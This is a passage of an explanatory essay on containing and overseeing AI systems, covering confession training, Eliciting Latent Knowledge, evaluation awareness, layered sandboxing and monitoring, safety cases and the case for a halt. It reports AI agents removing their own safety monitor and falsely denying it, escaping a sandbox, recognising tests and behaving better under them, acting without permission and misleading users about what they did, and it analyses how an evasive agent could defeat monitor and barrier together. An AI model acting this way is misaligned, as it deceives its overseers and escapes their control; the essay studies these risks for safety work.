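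Confessions also remained effective when the model answered without any chain of thought. This matters more now than when OpenAI published the work, because its newest models write down less of their reasoning. But the experiment was small and used one model, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept. The model also confesses only after it has acted, so a confession can alert a developer that an agent deleted the wrong files but can't undo the deletion.

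In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent doing internal coding work had removed its own safety monitor and "falsely claimed to the user" that it had not (OpenAI's words, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra and reports that OpenAI did not yet know whether the model had followed its instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring. According to The Pulse of NH, the agent had considered whether to keep the monitor, so confusion seems a less natural explanation for its false statement than for a miscounted sentence. This sort of false report is still easier to deal with, because anyone with access to the program can see whether the monitor is there, so developers can reliably reward a true answer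 and penalise a false one.

### What the judge would believe

Training a model to be candid is much harder when nobody can check what it says. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions by looking at the predicted video. But some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture of it. The people watching would see nothing wrong, even though the predictor would have to represent the theft internally to predict the video correctly.

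They want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so they train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on cases where they know the answer. A reporter could do perfectly in that training either by translating the information in the predictor's internal state or by working out what a person watching the video would believe and giving that as its answer.

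| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person would answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two differ only in the bottom row, where people need help most and can't provide correct training examples. If a case like that gets into the training data by accident, a person will label it "Yes", and training will penalise the reporter that gave the true answer.

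People could install better sensors, or use other AIs to examine each case, to label more cases correctly. This would help with the cases they had learned to understand, but a reporter could then learn to imitate people with better sensors and assistants, and a sufficiently clever theft might fool them too. Another approach is to favour simple reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than imitating a person. Whether it is depends on how the predictor represents the world. Translation might be easy if the predictor uses concepts much like ours, but if it tracks the vault in terms that have no counterpart in human thought, finding "the diamond" among them could be harder than predicting what a person would say.

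Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a method that would work even in the worst case. For each proposal they considered, they could describe a situation in which it produced the wrong reporter. Their results show that nobody had a method guaranteed to work, but the standard is severe, and failing it doesn't mean that ordinary training usually goes wrong. Training may well tend to produce an honest reporter, though in the worrying cases people couldn't tell from the reporter's answers whether it was honest.

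The problem arises whenever people train a model to be candid by judging its reports. Kalai's scoring rule needs an answer key, and a model trained with a faulty key learns how confident to be that its answer will match the key. The errors that ChatGPT agent seems to have found in Wikipedia are a small, harmless example. A probe that detects lies has the same problem because it also learns from people's labels.

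*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong discussion of confession training, includes a commenter's objection that a confession saying "this is fine" can be as hard to check as the answer it describes. Suppose an AI designs a bridge with a subtle weakness and confesses to nothing. A judge who can't find the weakness in the design can't tell that the confession is false, so it gets the same reward as a true one. The commenter accepts that confession training can reveal faults a person would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. The commenter thinks this is probably true of current models but won't stay true for long.

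OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge is the best evidence on the other side, since the model became more honest under a judge it could have fooled. But a stronger evaluator was available to check the confessions afterwards and could recognise the faults. The experiment shows that honesty can spread beyond what the immediate judge can enforce. How far it spreads is still unknown, but researchers can study this without waiting for a superintelligence. They can withhold evidence from the people or models doing the training, then use it to check whether the trained model reports what its trainers couldn't have known.

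### Holding systems to what is true

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes judging an AI system by whether its statements are true, which doesn't require finding out what the system believes. The paper distinguishes *honesty*, saying what one believes, from *truthfulness*, saying what is true. A model that sincerely repeats an error from Wikipedia is honest but not truthful. A court usually has to establish what a person knew before it can call a false statement a lie, and nobody can reliably establish what an AI knew.

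No system could avoid every false statement, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays would count, because giving a different date each time is an easily detected reason for doubt. A forecast that was sensible when made would not count, even if it turned out wrong. This standard is stricter than the one people generally apply to each other, but Evans and colleagues think that is reasonable because developers can design AI systems to meet it. They suggest that some institutions could certify systems before release and others could rule on disputed statements afterwards.

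Such institutions would need to decide what is true, which gives them a worrying amount of power. Evans and colleagues recognise that a government or company could use a truthfulness standard to suppress inconvenient views or to train models to repeat propaganda. The risk is smallest for statements with a clear, public check, such as claims that a test passed or a monitor is running. These statements also matter most in supervising agents, so a standard limited to them would be only slightly less useful for supervision.

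GPT-5.6 Sol's report on its faulty temperature converter misled the user without saying anything strictly false, so a ban on false statements would still miss reports like it. The confession format suits such reports better because the model must go through each instruction and state whether it complied, which leaves less room for an accurate but useless answer.

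## Do the two strategies compete, or does each need the other?

AI companies now use containment and transparency together, but the two sometimes conflict. A barrier that keeps an agent from reaching other systems can also keep people from seeing what the agent is doing.

### When the barrier blocks the view

Anthropic ran into this with Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine separates the agent's code from the rest of the user's computer. Many companies install security software on employees' computers to detect intruders, but it couldn't monitor individual activities inside the virtual machine, which appeared as one opaque program. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. If the logs show that an agent deleted a folder, for example, the administrator is too late to stop it.

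If a malicious document tricks an agent into sending out confidential data, even a complete log may show only a successful request that the agent had permission to make. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect documents and other tool results before the agent reads them, although this slows the agent down and won't catch everything.

Anthropic gave up some isolation in Cowork and gained visibility. Cowork can use helper programs that connect it to other software on the computer, such as a database. Anthropic first ran these programs inside the virtual machine, where they were harder to audit and some couldn't work. It then moved them outside, and administrators now decide which to allow, as they would with any other software.

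Monitoring can also weaken a barrier, because a log or an alert has to leave the box. Lampson's problem therefore applies to an agent's records as well as its answers. Another agent may also read those records. After Anthropic's exercise with the malicious prompt, staff shared the working prompt in an internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. The staff added a marker to the discussion to detect whether anything picked up the prompt.

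Engineers can solve much of this. For instance, Ozer and Nti kept their logs outside the agents' containers, where the agents couldn't rewrite them. It is harder to keep people watching closely when they trust the barrier. Anthropic says that a tight perimeter lets developers relax oversight, and it provides a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. This saves many tedious approvals, but if the barrier fails, there may be nobody watching. OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

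### Tests that a model recognises

Developers test a dangerous model in a sealed environment so that its mistakes do no harm, but the isolation may show the model that it is being tested. The emails come from a company that doesn't exist, the web pages never change, and nobody outside ever replies. A model that detects the test may behave better than it would in real use.

Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it believes are real, and never in a task it recognises as a test. Its developers will see misbehaviour in 9.8% of tests if it recognises 2% of them, in 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%, and in only 1% if it recognises 90%. The observed rate would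 fall almost tenfold, even though the model would still misbehave just as often in tasks it believes are real.

On these assumptions, a rise to 20.6% distorts the results only a little. But a model can recognise a test without writing so, and rates based on its written reasoning may therefore be too low. Newer figures aren't directly comparable. Ozer and Nti's agents wondered about a grader or auditor in 35% of cheating episodes, which shows attention to being checked but not necessarily a belief that the task was artificial. The experiments that switched off Claude models' internal representations of being tested are more worrying, because they suggest that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour.

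David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, has raised the same concern. He fears that the latest models may aim for a good score when they know they are being tested and behave completely differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but the most realistic test gives the model real access, which the box is supposed to prevent. They can partly avoid this conflict by making the box harder to notice. Anthropic says that in Cowork's first version, the agent ran as an ordinary user of its virtual machine "with no awareness it was sandboxed". A capable model that looked for signs of a virtual machine might still find them. Developers can also widen a model's access in small steps and watch it at each one, but the model could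 behave well until it had the access it needed.

### Why neither is enough alone

Finding out that a system is dangerous doesn't stop it. In September, OpenAI's escaped agent kept running for hours after the first alert. The company has since introduced a central off switch called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a research job needs Control Room's authorisation to get output from a model. Once a job is ordered to stop, it can get output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses access. This makes stopping a job much more reliable, but a person or monitoring system still has to decide to order the stop.

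Containment also protects the evidence that transparency depends on. An agent that can edit its logs or remove its monitor, as GPT-6 Astra did during internal coding work, can leave people with a false picture of what it has done.

Keepers can't tell from containment alone when to release a model. If it spends a month in a sandbox without escaping, they learn something about the sandbox, but the model may be harmless, may have tried to escape and failed, or may be waiting to try. They need other evidence to tell which.

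OpenAI had such evidence when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. According to the report, it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI could easily act on these findings because it still controlled who could use the model, whereas after a public release they would have come too late to protect some users.

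### OpenAI's four layers

In August 2026, OpenAI listed three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security measures. The policy it published on 18 November has four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. In the policy, OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can intervene.

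The policy relies on different layers at different stages. During training, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. The model needs wider access once employees, and later customers, start using it for practical work, so alignment and system-level controls matter more. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

This is close to what Bostrom expected in 2014, when he treated boxing as a temporary aid while the lasting problem of motives was solved. It also makes evaluation awareness more important. OpenAI relaxes the sandbox as it gains confidence in a model's alignment, but much of that confidence comes from watching the model inside the sandbox. If the model recognised its tests, it could behave well partly because it was in the sandbox, and the company could then relax the sandbox because of that behaviour.

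### What a second layer adds

Suppose a barrier fails to stop 5% of an agent's escape attempts, and a monitor misses 10% of all attempts. If the two failures are independent, both layers fail in 5% × 10% = 0.5% of attempts.

Now suppose that whatever ability gets an agent past the barrier also gets it past the monitor. In 1,000 attempts the barrier still fails 50 times and the monitor still misses 100, but all 50 escapes are among the 100 misses. Both layers then fail in 5% of attempts, which is ten times as many as before and the most possible, because the barrier itself fails only 5% of the time. The monitor adds no protection against escapes, even though it still catches 90% of all attempts. If it instead misses only 40% of the escapes, both layers fail in 2% of attempts.

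The more plausible figure depends on why the agent is escaping. If it is only trying to finish a task, independence is a reasonable guess and may even be pessimistic, because the agent has no particular reason to hide and an escape produces unusual activity. OpenAI's monitors flagged the September escape as it happened and the July one in a replay. But these are only two cases, and we would not know about an escape that no one noticed.

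If the agent is deliberately evading control, a figure nearer 5% seems more realistic. Hacking skill can help it attack the monitor as well as the barrier, and the ability to plan without writing much down helps it hide either attack. Astra was better at hacking than earlier models, and its reasoning revealed less. The two layers may also fail for the same human reasons, such as a rushed team configuring both. In August, OpenAI expected its models to soon drive most of its security work, including defence against other models. Defences built from a model similar to the agent could overlook the same flaws that the agent exploits.

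Designers can reduce this overlap by using monitors that rely on different evidence. Business Today describes OpenAI's first monitoring stage as probes that read a model's activations. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript. A model that keeps its plan out of its reasoning may still reveal it in its activations. Designers should also measure how often the monitor catches successful escapes, since a detection rate for all misbehaviour can hide missed escapes. OpenAI's October tests moved in this direction by checking whether agents could exploit a route while concealing their actions.

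Robinson wants AI companies to have the redundancy of nuclear power plants and busy airports, and thinks they have much less now. More layers would probably help. But a misaligned agent, unlike a reactor, might look for a weakness that its safety systems share, so engineers can't assume that a fourth or fifth layer will reduce the risk as much as it would in a power plant.

### Making the case for safety

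Someone has to judge whether the layers together are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer would then have to argue that the system is safe, instead of waiting for someone else to show that it isn't.

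For example, a developer might claim that a training run won't damage any outside organisation because the model rarely tries to leave its sandbox, the sandbox stops most attempts, and staff will notice and halt the rest in time. Tests of the model would support the first part of the argument, attacks on the sandbox the second, and drills the third. A critic could then ask whether the model recognised the tests, or whether the same skill would let it escape the sandbox and evade the staff. Writing the argument down makes its assumptions easier to find, though they may still be false.

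In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express groups the technical safeguards under three headings:

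- *Alignment training.* Developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further progress, and keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought.
- *Containment.* They should have models attack the sandboxes, the research systems around them and every service a model could touch, including the stored copy of the web.
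- *Monitoring.* They should run live monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible and can pause a run automatically.

thezvi's outline of the operating procedures includes written dissents that imagine how a run could go wrong, approval by senior leaders, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, and leave out the later use of a model by staff or customers.

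thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that it enumerates risks, since a list can include only the risks its writers thought of. Carlsmith's argument about strategies that people can't foresee raises the same difficulty. Repeated repairs don't remove it either. thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, compares patching one problem after another to sitting on a time bomb.

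He also wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This would be an improvement, because failed attempts are some of the best evidence a sandbox can provide. If only successful escapes counted, a company could make a misaligned model look safer by building a stronger sandbox, without changing the model's aims.

According to Raj, by November every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. The company had called real safety cases an aspiration six weeks earlier, so the approved documents presumably fall well short of the standard in aviation.

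Outsiders are also starting to test parts of the argument. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims about *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
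- strong tests and simulated attacks do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence if a model can hide the reasoning behind subversion. The assessors' independence is also limited. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

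### An AI that explains and doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build both strategies into the system itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a *Scientist AI* that has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other weighs these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The design restricts what the system does, as an oracle's box would, and the system's explanations and stated uncertainty are meant to let people check its work.

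Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guard for AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, and the Scientist AI finds two theories that fit the evidence. Under the first, which it considers 97% likely, the folder holds temporary files and deleting it is harmless. Under the second, which it considers 3% likely, the folder holds the only copy of a hospital's records. The chance of serious harm is therefore 3%, so the guard blocks the deletion if the operators allow at most 0.1%. A guard that considered only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

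Under this proposal, the guard has no goals and so no motive to collude with the agent it guards, which addresses one of Carlsmith's worries about using untrusted systems as guards. The guard also assigns probabilities to outcomes, so it can be cautious when they are uncertain.

But the developers would have to train a network to approximate the right probabilities, and its errors might be largest in the unfamiliar situations where people most need the guard. An agent could also search for those errors by submitting many plans, so this guard, like any other automated gatekeeper, would need a limit on how many plans an agent can submit.

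Bengio's system is supposed to separate what is true from what people say is true. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has shown that training reliably achieves this for facts people can't check, such as whether the diamond in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has been stolen.

Users could also turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and having another program carry it out. Branwen's argument about speed suggests that many would. The design might therefore make its developers' own system safer without preventing others from building a dangerous agent with it. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show how well a finished system would work or whether it could compete with ordinary agents.

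### The case for not building it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Training favours systems that pursue goals effectively, they say, but developers can't choose which goals a system ends up with, and it is "vanishingly unlikely" that those goals will match human values. In their view, a superintelligence would seek resources that people need to live, and people would lose the resulting conflict as surely as they lose to the chess program Stockfish, whose victory can be predicted without knowing which moves it will play.

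If this is right, neither containment nor transparency solves the problem. Anyone containing a superintelligence would have to block actions they couldn't foresee. A perfect view of its internals might warn them that its goals were bad, but they would still need a way to give it good ones, and enough restraint to leave it switched off until then. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI, with a possible exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

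The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. Strong human players can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen, and containment tries to give people a similar advantage. But chess has fixed rules and a board everyone can see. The keepers of a superintelligence wouldn't know how large their advantage was or whether the system had found a way to cancel it. Critics also question the premises. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found the situation worrying, but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest", and the writer Ian Leslie was not convinced that superintelligence is imminent or would probably destroy humanity.

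The claim about goals matters most. Safeguards that halve the risk from each new system could give researchers enough time to learn how to produce good goals if that is merely difficult, but they only delay the disaster if good goals are vanishingly unlikely. We can't tell which is true from today's models, because a system can behave well when it is weak and supervised without having goals that would be safe in a superintelligence. The people who favour a halt have a strong point, since a mistake about a superintelligence's goals might be impossible to correct.

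A halt would also require governments to agree to it and detect violations, and competition gives them reasons not to do either. It would not deal with the agents that already exist, which people would still need to confine and monitor.

OpenAI has proposed something between a halt and unrestricted development. InfoCom reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared safety standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety methods grew. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. Monitorability would be the main test for the first limit, so a developer would need to show that people could still see what its models were doing before making them more capable.

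The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI favours measuring capability with *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.
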